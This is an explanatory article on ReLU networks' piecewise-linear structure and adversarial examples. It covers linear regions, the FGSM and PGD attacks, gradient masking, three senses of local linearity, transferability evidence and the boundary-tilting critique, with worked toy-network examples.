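# Local linearity of ReLU networks and adversarial examples

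## What do "locally linear" and "adversarial example" mean for a ReLU network?

A neural network uses layers of small computing units to turn an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, and its formula is ReLU(t) = max(0, t). *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes these networks as among the most common models in machine learning.

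An image classifier that correctly labels nearly every ordinary photograph can mislabel the same photographs after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. The altered photographs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier explanations had cited the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reported that networks became harder to fool when trained to be more linear around their training data. The two claims seem to contradict each other, but much of the conflict depends on what "linear" refers to.

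### Activation patterns and linear regions

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

f = 2h₁ − h₂

A unit is on at an input if its output there is positive, and off if its output is zero. The activation pattern at an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. In this network, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₂ = x₁ + 1 cross at (0, 1) and cut the plane into four wedges, one for each pattern that two units allow.

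| Units on | Inputs | f in the wedge | Gradient of f | A sample input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ < x₁ + 1 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 | (1, 3) | (2, 1), where f = 2 |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (2, 2) | (0, 3), where f = 4 |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ < x₁ + 1 | −x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, −1), where f = −2 |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (−2, 1), where f = 0 |

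At (2, 1) both units are on, since 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 are positive. Each ReLU then returns its input unchanged, so f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 3. The gradient, the vector of rates at which f changes with each input, is (1, 3) there and everywhere else in the wedge.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, carry out the same calculation for any depth. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices of a network with two hidden layers, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ its bias vectors. For a given input x, let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every first-layer unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. Let D₂ be the same for the second layer. Applying the ReLUs at x then amounts to multiplying by D₁ and D₂:

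f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Vx + a

Here V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, and a collects the bias terms. A deeper network has a longer product. V and a depend on x only through the activation pattern, so all inputs with the same pattern share them. Strictly speaking, Vx + a is affine, but "linear" in this literature nearly always means affine. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), V = 2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (1, 3), as before.

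A linear region is a maximal set of inputs that share one activation pattern. It is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two inputs in the region never leaves it. A first-layer unit is on wherever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, and these inputs form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, every number entering the second layer is an affine function of the input x, so each second-layer unit is also on in a half-space, and the argument repeats layer by layer. The region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one per hidden unit, and an intersection of convex sets is convex. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) makes this argument with a mix of strict and weak inequalities, so it holds whichever side the boundary points are assigned to.

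Most robustness papers call such a region a polytope. Stargalla and colleagues reserve that word for bounded shapes and use polyhedron for the general case, which is the safer term here, since all four wedges run off to infinity. The picture also survives the usual architectural additions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, note that it covers convolutional layers, residual connections, and average and max pooling. (For max pooling the pattern must also record which entry is the largest.)

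Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. One of their small networks, with six hidden units, has seven, five, four or three regions depending on the definition. The two-unit network above has four under all six definitions, because its four wedges have four different gradients. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use "activation region" for the set of inputs with one pattern and "linear region" for a connected piece of input space on which the gradient never jumps. A linear region in this sense need not be convex, and it can contain several activation regions, for instance where a whole layer is off and the output no longer depends on the earlier units. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that, for typical weights, most activation regions have distinct gradients, so counting activation regions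 instead of linear regions rarely changes the total much.

Crossing a boundary between linear regions changes the gradient abruptly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) illustrates this with a toy two-unit network that scores loan applicants by age and income. Along the straight line from age 20 with an income of $30,000 a year to age 30 with $50,000, the first unit switches on at about age 23.3 and the second switches off at about 26.7. The network is exactly affine on each of the three resulting segments, with a different gradient on each.

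### Perturbation balls, attacks and adversarial training

The perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it:

B(x, ε) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

The norm determines the shape of the ball. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate, and its ball is a square in two dimensions and a hypercube in higher dimensions. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the change, and its ball is a disc in two dimensions and a solid sphere in higher dimensions. For images, ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞ means that every pixel may change by up to 4 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

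Suppose the network gives x its correct label y. An adversarial example is then any x + δ in the ball that the network labels otherwise:

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where fᵢ is the score for class i. The definition assumes that y is still the right answer throughout the ball, which is a claim about the world and not about the network. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it for very small ε on the ground that a digital image discards differences below 1/255 anyway. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset they used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above that threshold, and argued that people can still read the altered digits.

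An attacker usually searches for adversarial examples using the loss ℓ(x, y), which training reduces and which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the δ in the ball that makes ℓ(x + δ, y) largest, but finding it exactly is NP-hard in general. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss with its tangent, ℓ(x, y) + δ·∇ₓℓ(x, y), where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the best δ for the tangent moves every coordinate by the full ε, up where the loss's derivative is positive and down where it is negative.

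x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y))

The tangent then predicts a rise of ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Goodfellow and colleagues based their high-dimensional argument on the fact that this sum has one term per input coordinate.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓℓ(xᵗ, y)))

The projection Π moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard attack, restarting it from many random points in the ball. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out.

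Both attacks can be worked out by hand on the two-unit network. Suppose the network outputs A when f > 0 and B otherwise, the correct label of (2, 1) is A, and the loss is the logistic loss ℓ = log(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Raising the loss means lowering f, whose gradient is (1, 3), so FGSM subtracts ε from both coordinates and f falls by (1 + 3)ε. Since f starts at 2, the output changes to B once ε passes 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the attack reaches (1.4, 0.4), where h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 2 and f = −0.4. PGD with three steps of 0.2 ends at the same point because the signs of the gradient stay the same at every step.

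Now take (−2, 1), where both units are off, and let its correct label be B. With ε = 1.5 the ball contains (−0.5, 2.5), where f = 2 and the network wrongly outputs A. FGSM does not find this point because the gradient at (−2, 1) is zero, so the attack never moves. PGD also stays put if it starts at (−2, 1). With a random start it does slightly better, since about one start in eighteen falls in the corner of the square where the output is already A. This is a small example of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients do not guide the attack to adversarial examples. The usual form in large networks is more complicated. Qin and colleagues describe loss surfaces so convoluted near the training data that a few gradient steps do not help the attack.

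Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over the network's parameters θ of a worst case over the ball:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)

In practice, PGD or FGSM is used to approximate the inner maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a training loss that came half from the clean input and half from its FGSM counterpart. Each PGD step requires another backward pass through the network, so the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Single-step training requires much less computation, but its effectiveness depends on how accurate its linear approximation of the loss is.

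### Three senses of "locally linear"

When a paper describes a network as locally linear around x, it may mean any of three things.

The strictest sense, which we call the region sense, requires the whole ball B(x, ε) to lie inside one linear region. No ReLU unit then changes state anywhere in the ball, and f is exactly Vx + a on all of it. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) use this sense in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* and train networks to enlarge the biggest ball that fits. A single unit that switches near the edge of the ball violates this condition, however little that unit contributes to the output.

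The gradient sense asks only that the input gradient hardly change across the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure it by what they call gradient alignment:

average of cos(∇ₓℓ(x, y), ∇ₓℓ(x + η, y)), with η drawn uniformly from the ball

The value is 1 if the loss is linear across the ball and near 0 if gradients at different points are almost at right angles. If the gradient is constant in the ball, FGSM always finds the worst perturbation there, so more steps don't improve the attack.

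In the tangent sense, what counts is the value of the loss. Qin and colleagues define the linearity error as the largest gap, over the ball, between the loss and its tangent prediction:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ₓℓ(x)|

Finding that maximum requires a search, so a measured γ is a lower bound. Rocamora and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2024 that needs less computation, and *SORA* (2026) restates it. The method draws two random points x_a and x_b from the ball and a random weight α between 0 and 1, mixes the points into x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b, and computes the squared gap |ℓ(x_c) − (1 − α)ℓ(x_a) − αℓ(x_b)|². This needs three forward passes and no gradient. Because the method averages over random points, whereas γ is the value at the worst point, it can miss a sharp kink in a small part of the ball.

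The three senses give different results even in the two-unit network. The ball of radius 0.6 around (2, 1) lies entirely in the wedge where both units are on, so the region sense holds. The loss gradient points in the same direction throughout the ball, so the gradient alignment is exactly 1. The gradient's length varies almost fiftyfold, but the alignment is a cosine and doesn't measure length. The linearity error is about 0.50, four times the loss at (2, 1), which is 0.13. All of that error comes from the logarithm in the loss, not from the ReLUs. The logarithm makes the loss nonlinear even where f is linear, so a paper that measures the linearity of the loss measures the combined effect of the logarithm and the ReLUs.

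The region sense can also fail while the tangent remains accurate. Adding a third hidden unit, 0.001·ReLU(x₁ − 2.1), to f puts a region boundary through the same ball, only 0.1 from (2, 1), so the region sense fails. Yet f departs from its tangent by at most 0.0005 in the ball. Real networks have thousands of units or more, many with small effects, so the number of boundaries crossing a ball is, by itself, weak evidence of how well the tangent predicts the loss.

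Local linearity in the gradient sense implies local linearity in the tangent sense. The gap between the loss and its tangent at x + δ is the change in the gradient, accumulated along the path from x, so the gap is small if both the length and direction of the gradient barely change. The converse fails because a loss with many shallow ripples can stay close to its tangent while its gradient swings back and forth.

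### Linear is not the same as flat

None of the three senses involves the size of the gradient. Lee and colleagues state that a stable gradient "can be large or small", and the two-unit network has a case of each. With ε = 0.6, the balls around (2, 1) and (−2, 1) each lie inside a single linear region, so f is exactly linear on both. The ball around (2, 1) contains an adversarial example because f is steep there, while the ball around (−2, 1) contains none because f is constant and the answer is always B.

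Qin and colleagues prove a bound that keeps the two quantities apart. For every δ in the ball,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The first term on the right is the change that the gradient predicts, and the second is the linearity error. If both are small, an attacker can change the loss only slightly. Driving γ to zero while the gradient stays large makes the network locally linear but leaves it easy to attack in one step.

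The effect of steepness also depends on the margin, |f(x)|. Multiplying f by ten makes both f and its gradient ten times as large, so it does not change which inputs are adversarial examples. For a linear f under an ℓ∞ limit, the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute derivatives. At (2, 1) this is 2/4 = 0.5, the threshold at which FGSM began to succeed.

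In trained networks, flatness and linearity tend to occur together. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports Rocamora and colleagues' sampled error on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs for three models, trained normally, with a penalty on the length of the input gradient, and with adversarial training. Both robust models had errors about two orders of magnitude lower than the normally trained one, even though the gradient penalty targets steepness, not curvature. Part of that drop may be due to scale, because the measure squares the gap. A loss surface with the same shape but a tenth of the height would have an error a hundred times lower without being any straighter.

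## Why would linearity in high dimensions cause adversarial examples?

Researchers at first suspected non-linearity. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimiser to find the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. The changes were tiny, although the same networks did well on new test images. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of input space, so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to nearly every test image, like the rational numbers among the reals.

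Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn the comparison into a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets a perfect test score. But every number it classifies correctly has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, all of which it misclassifies.

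Szegedy and colleagues suggested that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are highly non-linear, but two of their own findings fit that explanation badly. Their optimiser also found adversarial examples for softmax regression, a model with no hidden layer that computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums to probabilities. Many adversarial examples also transferred, meaning that an image made to fool one network fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different images. Gu and Rigazio later measured the pockets in which adversarial examples lie and found them fairly large and locally continuous, according to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2020).

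### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that an ordinary linear model is enough to produce adversarial examples. Take a model that scores an input x by the weighted sum w·x, with one weight for each of the n input values, and add a perturbation η:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The score changes by w·η, which is w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can choose each ηᵢ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. The most that term i can contribute is ε|wᵢ|, which takes a full step of ε in the direction of the sign of wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and with m for the mean absolute weight it raises the score by

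w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

The limit on each pixel stays the same as the image gains pixels, but each new pixel adds a term to the sum. Suppose ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528.

| Image | n | Change from ε·sign(w) | Typical change from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
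| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 |

The last column is for an attacker who changes every value by the full ε but picks each sign at random. The terms then mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and, if all weights have the same size, a standard deviation of ε·m·√n. Each pixel changes by as much as before, but the typical effect on the score is smaller by a factor of √n, which is 55 for the small image and 388 for the large one. This is why visible random noise can leave a photograph's label unchanged, while a much fainter pattern with the right signs changes it.

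Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds only to the part of the input that aligns with its weights, even when that part is faint and the rest of the input is strong.

The pockets hypothesis also explains why random noise fails, since noise would rarely land in a pocket. But the linear explanation puts adversarial examples in a much larger region. In a linear model, misclassified inputs fill the whole half-space beyond the decision boundary, so an attacker who crosses the boundary and keeps going in the same direction stays in that half-space. Random steps fail because they run almost parallel to the boundary, even though the region beyond it is large.

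The choice of norm accounts for part of the growth with n. A pattern of ±ε has Euclidean length ε√n, so the ℓ∞ limit allows longer perturbations in higher dimensions. The length is 1.7 for the small image and 12 for the large one. The formula also assumes that m stays fixed as n grows, and Tanay and Griffin object that w·x would then grow too.

Measurements on trained networks show a much weaker effect of dimension than the formula ε·m·n suggests. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, trained separate networks at each size, and measured the mean squared pixel change that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on pictures of vegetable seeds, this fell from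 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400. The typical change per pixel, which is the square root of this, fell by a factor of about 2.4 while n rose 39-fold. With m and the required change in score fixed, the formula predicts a 39-fold fall. The change needed did fall as n rose, as the formula predicts, but they leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the architecture of the networks.

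### From a linear model to FGSM

A deep network has no single weight vector w. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that it still behaves enough like a linear model near an input for the same attack to work, with w replaced by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This turns ε·sign(w) into the FGSM step, which needs one gradient calculation, while the optimiser used in 2013 needed many.

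For logistic regression, the two-class linear model, FGSM is exact. The loss there depends on the input only through w·x + b, so whatever moves that sum furthest in the wrong direction also raises the loss most. With labels y = ±1, the worst loss in the perturbation ball is

log(1 + exp(ε·m·n − y(w·x + b)))

The attack thus reduces the margin y(w·x + b) by ε·m·n, and training on the loss computed with this reduced margin is adversarial training without a search. Because ε·m·n is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, this resembles ordinary training with L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on that sum. But the L1 penalty remains however confident the model becomes, whereas the adversarial loss flattens out once the margin is large.

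Adversarial training and L1 weight decay differ even more in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried both on the MNIST digits with maxout networks, which are piecewise linear like ReLU networks because each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Training with FGSM at ε = 0.25 gave good results, but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong, leaving more than 5% error on the training set. They concluded that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every unit at once. The formula ε·m·n therefore describes an attack on one weighted sum, and applying it to each unit separately greatly overestimates how vulnerable a deep network is.

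Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks with non-linear units are nearly linear because their designers want them to be. ReLU and maxout units pass gradients through unchanged over large parts of their range, which makes training easier. Even with sigmoid units, whose output flattens at both ends, practitioners tune the network so that the units mostly operate in the steep, almost straight middle.

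### What the 2014 experiments found

The first FGSM results are now dated because they come from small models and easy datasets, and predate the standard use of multi-step attacks such as PGD. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
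|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. The two linear models show that adversarial examples require neither depth nor non-linear units. They provide little evidence about high dimensions, though, because an MNIST image has only 784 pixels and the attack's strength comes from the large ε. With m = 0.01, ε·m·n is 1.96, about twice its value for a CIFAR-sized image with ε = 8/255.

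For the maxout networks, the error rates show that the gradient at the clean image points towards misclassified images and that one long step usually reaches them. Near-linearity would produce this result, but so would a loss that curves strongly upwards along the same line or climbs in irregular steps, because the experiment records only the predicted class at the end of the step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that iterative attacks such as PGD do better than FGSM, which would be the best possible attack if the loss were exactly linear in the ball.

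A control experiment supports the distinction between aligned and random changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and FGSM still fooled them on 86.2% of the test images. The rate was 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to FGSM, but random noise failed to protect the networks, as one would expect from the cancellation argument.

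The paper also plots the ten logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) for one image, a handwritten 4, as ε runs from large negative to large positive values along the FGSM direction. The curves are visibly piecewise linear, and wrong classes score highest over long stretches of ε. The shape alone is not evidence for the linearity explanation, because the logits of any maxout or ReLU network are piecewise linear along every straight line through input space. But the straight stretches are long and the errors contiguous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in narrow pockets. The plot covers only one image and one direction.

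Linear scores also keep growing with distance from the data, and Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why networks give confident answers to meaningless inputs. They fed Gaussian noise to models trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above one half. The deep maxout network erred on 98.35% of the noise images, while softmax regression, which is exactly linear, erred on 59.8%. The extent of the problem must therefore depend on something besides linearity, such as the size of the weights.

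### Why would different models share adversarial examples?

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that several explanations, including "too nonlinear" and "too linear", offer nothing simple and intuitive to test by experiment. Transfer, in which the same adversarial example fools separately trained networks, comes closest to such a test. If adversarial examples were isolated points produced by each network's quirks, we would not expect them to transfer.

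Under the linear account, an adversarial perturbation can transfer between models that only roughly resemble each other. Suppose an attacker computes ε·sign(w) for one linear model and applies it to another whose weights are all of size m. If the two models' weights have the same sign on a fraction p of the n inputs, the second model's score moves by ε·m·n·(2p − 1). At 60% agreement, this is a fifth of the maximum. For the 224 × 224 image above, the score still moves by 9.4, compared with 0.12 for random signs. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. This would explain why different models often assign the same wrong label to an adversarial example.

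To test the idea, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models: softmax regression and, for contrast, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. When a shallow model misclassified an example that the maxout network also got wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Over all of the maxout network's errors, the rates were 54.6% for softmax regression and 16.0% for the RBF network, which implies that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of those examples and the RBF network about 29%.

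If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes for each digit, they would agree only 11% of the time, far below the 54.3% for the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network is itself partly linear, since it matched softmax regression's class about as often (53.6%). A simpler explanation is that almost any classifier confuses certain digits, so distorted 4s tend to be classified as 9s. If so, only the gap of 30 percentage points between the two shallow models supports linearity, and that gap comes from one network of each kind.

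*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how broad the shared region is. The paper first proved how many mutually perpendicular attacks a linear loss allows. If misclassification requires only a fraction α of the largest increase in loss that a perturbation of a given length can produce, then up to 1/α² perpendicular perturbations of that length can cause it, as long as the input has that many dimensions. For example, if α is 1/5, there can be up to 25. On MNIST, with perturbations of Euclidean length 5, the paper found an average of 44 perpendicular attacks on one fully connected ReLU network, of which 25 also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the attacks fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With a pair of convolutional networks, the numbers dropped to 15 and 2, so the shared region is much narrower for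 the kind of network that people use on photographs.

Another of their experiments separates exact linearity from approximate linearity. Using a method by Bastani and colleagues, they searched for adversarial examples only inside the linear region that contains the clean image. The search succeeded for 93% of the test images, so on this small network an attacker rarely needed to leave the region. But only 17% of these examples fooled the second network, against 95% for a single gradient step of fixed length. Part of the difference may come from perturbation size, because the confined search can return smaller perturbations that barely cross the first network's decision boundary. Even so, the exact affine function on one region seems largely specific to one network, and the networks instead share a trend over longer distances.

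Direct measurements of the decision boundaries support the same conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues found that, along adversarial directions, an MNIST network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the test images, and another undefended network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. An attacker who goes about a fifth further than needed to fool one network will therefore usually fool both. The boundaries were also close along lines between images of different classes, so the models resemble each other in general, not just along adversarial directions.

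Tramèr and colleagues also shifted 3s towards the average 7 and 7s towards the average 3, by a Euclidean length of 4, which required no trained model. This shift cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. The fully connected network's result is good support for the idea that the shared function is a linear classifier, but the convolutional network seems to depend on it much less.

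They also eliminated transfer by altering the two centre pixels of each image so that both had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model cannot use this pattern, since neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and separate the classes perfectly. Before the change, over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but neither one's perturbations worked on the other. Vulnerable models share adversarial examples when they have learned similar features, as models trained on the same data usually do.

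In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) prove that all linear classifiers that separate a given dataset share adversarial directions, and that linear classifiers trained on independent samples from one distribution share them with high probability. They extend the results to large classes of two-layer ReLU networks. Directions that fool these networks also fool linear classifiers, but the reverse need not hold. An attack on a ReLU network is therefore not guaranteed to succeed if it is built from the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized all networks resemble.

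*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also describes an explanation of transfer that doesn't mention linearity, in which classifiers that rely on the same weakly predictive features fail under the same perturbations. The experiment with the two centre pixels fits this explanation at least as well as the linear one. The explanations are compatible, since a linear model can rely on weakly predictive features by adding up hundreds of them, but evidence of transfer alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

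### Easy to train, easy to perturb

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that designers face a trade-off, because making networks nearly linear helps them train well but also makes them easy to fool. A saturated unit, whose output stops responding to its input, limits how much a perturbation can change the score, but it also blocks the gradient that training relies on.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the architecture of neural networks allows them to resist adversarial examples. A purely linear model cannot resist them, because it cannot be constant around each training image and still give different answers for different images. But the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with a hidden layer, given enough units, can come arbitrarily close to any reasonable function, including one that is flat around every training image. Ordinary training doesn't require that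 flatness, so they proposed adversarial training as a way to encourage it.

Their evidence for the trade-off is thin. Besides the shallow RBF network, whose confidence drops when an attack fools it, they tried a range of models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high error on its training set after stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. This shows that they could not train such models in 2014, but it doesn't prove that such training is impossible. They hoped that better optimisation methods would remove the conflict.

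## Does the argument hold up for linear classifiers themselves?

The formula ε·m·n is exact for a linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin examined the linear explanation on linear classifiers in 2016 and rejected it. They objected that the formula gives only w·η, the change in the score, while an attack works when that change is large relative to w·x, the score itself. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows, w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

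They tested this on the MNIST 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, adding slight noise to both versions and training a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. A linear SVM is trained to find the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Both models misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels. The altered digits looked equally distorted at both sizes.

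Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right, and it classified every new image correctly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, which changes each of those pixels by 0.5. A person couldn't classify the resulting image either. Increasing the input from 10,000 dimensions to a million would not change this.

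This example shows that not every high-dimensional linear classifier is vulnerable. That is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim, which was only that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. But the example also shows that their account is incomplete, because ε·m·n doesn't predict which datasets will lead to vulnerable classifiers.

Their last objection was that linear models on MNIST fail in a different way from deep networks on photographs. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network, are invisible and look like noise, while those that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. A simple classifier unsurprisingly misclassifies a 3 when a faint 7 is added to it, but this doesn't explain why a sophisticated one fails on changes nobody can see.

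### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of input space. A decision boundary must separate the classes within that part, but it also extends beyond it, where no training image constrains its angle. If the boundary is almost parallel to the data, every image lies close to it.

Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let class A have x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5, let class B have x₁ between −1.5 and −0.5, and let x₂ stay between −0.01 and 0.01 in both. Each of the following boundaries classifies every point correctly:

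| Boundary | Deviation angle | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0° | 1 |
| x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 | 84° | 0.10 |
| x₁ + 40x₂ = 0 | 89° | 0.025 |

With the last boundary, an attacker can fool the classifier at (1, 0) by lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.025. No data point has an x₂ that low, so the tilt doesn't reduce accuracy. If x₂ were exactly zero for every data point, the boundary could tilt as close to 90° as we liked, and the smallest successful perturbation would shrink towards zero.

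The deviation angle in the table is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. A nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer average, has a deviation angle of zero. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, each average's distance from the boundary is half the distance between the averages, multiplied by the cosine of the deviation angle. Tanay and Griffin therefore use the angle to measure how strong a classifier's adversarial examples are.

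The tilt can leave almost all labels unchanged even when the data has some spread in the second direction. In their example, the data follows a normal distribution with variances 1 and 10⁻⁶ in the two directions. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the inputs.

On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the strength of regularisation controlled the tilt. With strong regularisation, the SVM's deviation angle was about 4°. With weak regularisation, the angle was 83°, the training error approached zero and the test error rose. The weakly regularised SVM's weights looked like random noise, and smaller perturbations fooled it. The test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

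They also corrupted the half-black, half-white problem by replacing 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM that allowed some training errors had a deviation angle of 3°. An SVM that had to fit every corrupted image reached 87°, and barely perceptible, noise-like perturbations then fooled it. This weakens their last objection, because a linear classifier can fail in the same way as GoogLeNet if its boundary tilts far enough. The visible perturbations on MNIST are therefore a feature of well-regularised models, not of linear models in general.

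Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same tilting, caused by overfitting. They offered no experiment on deep networks to support this.

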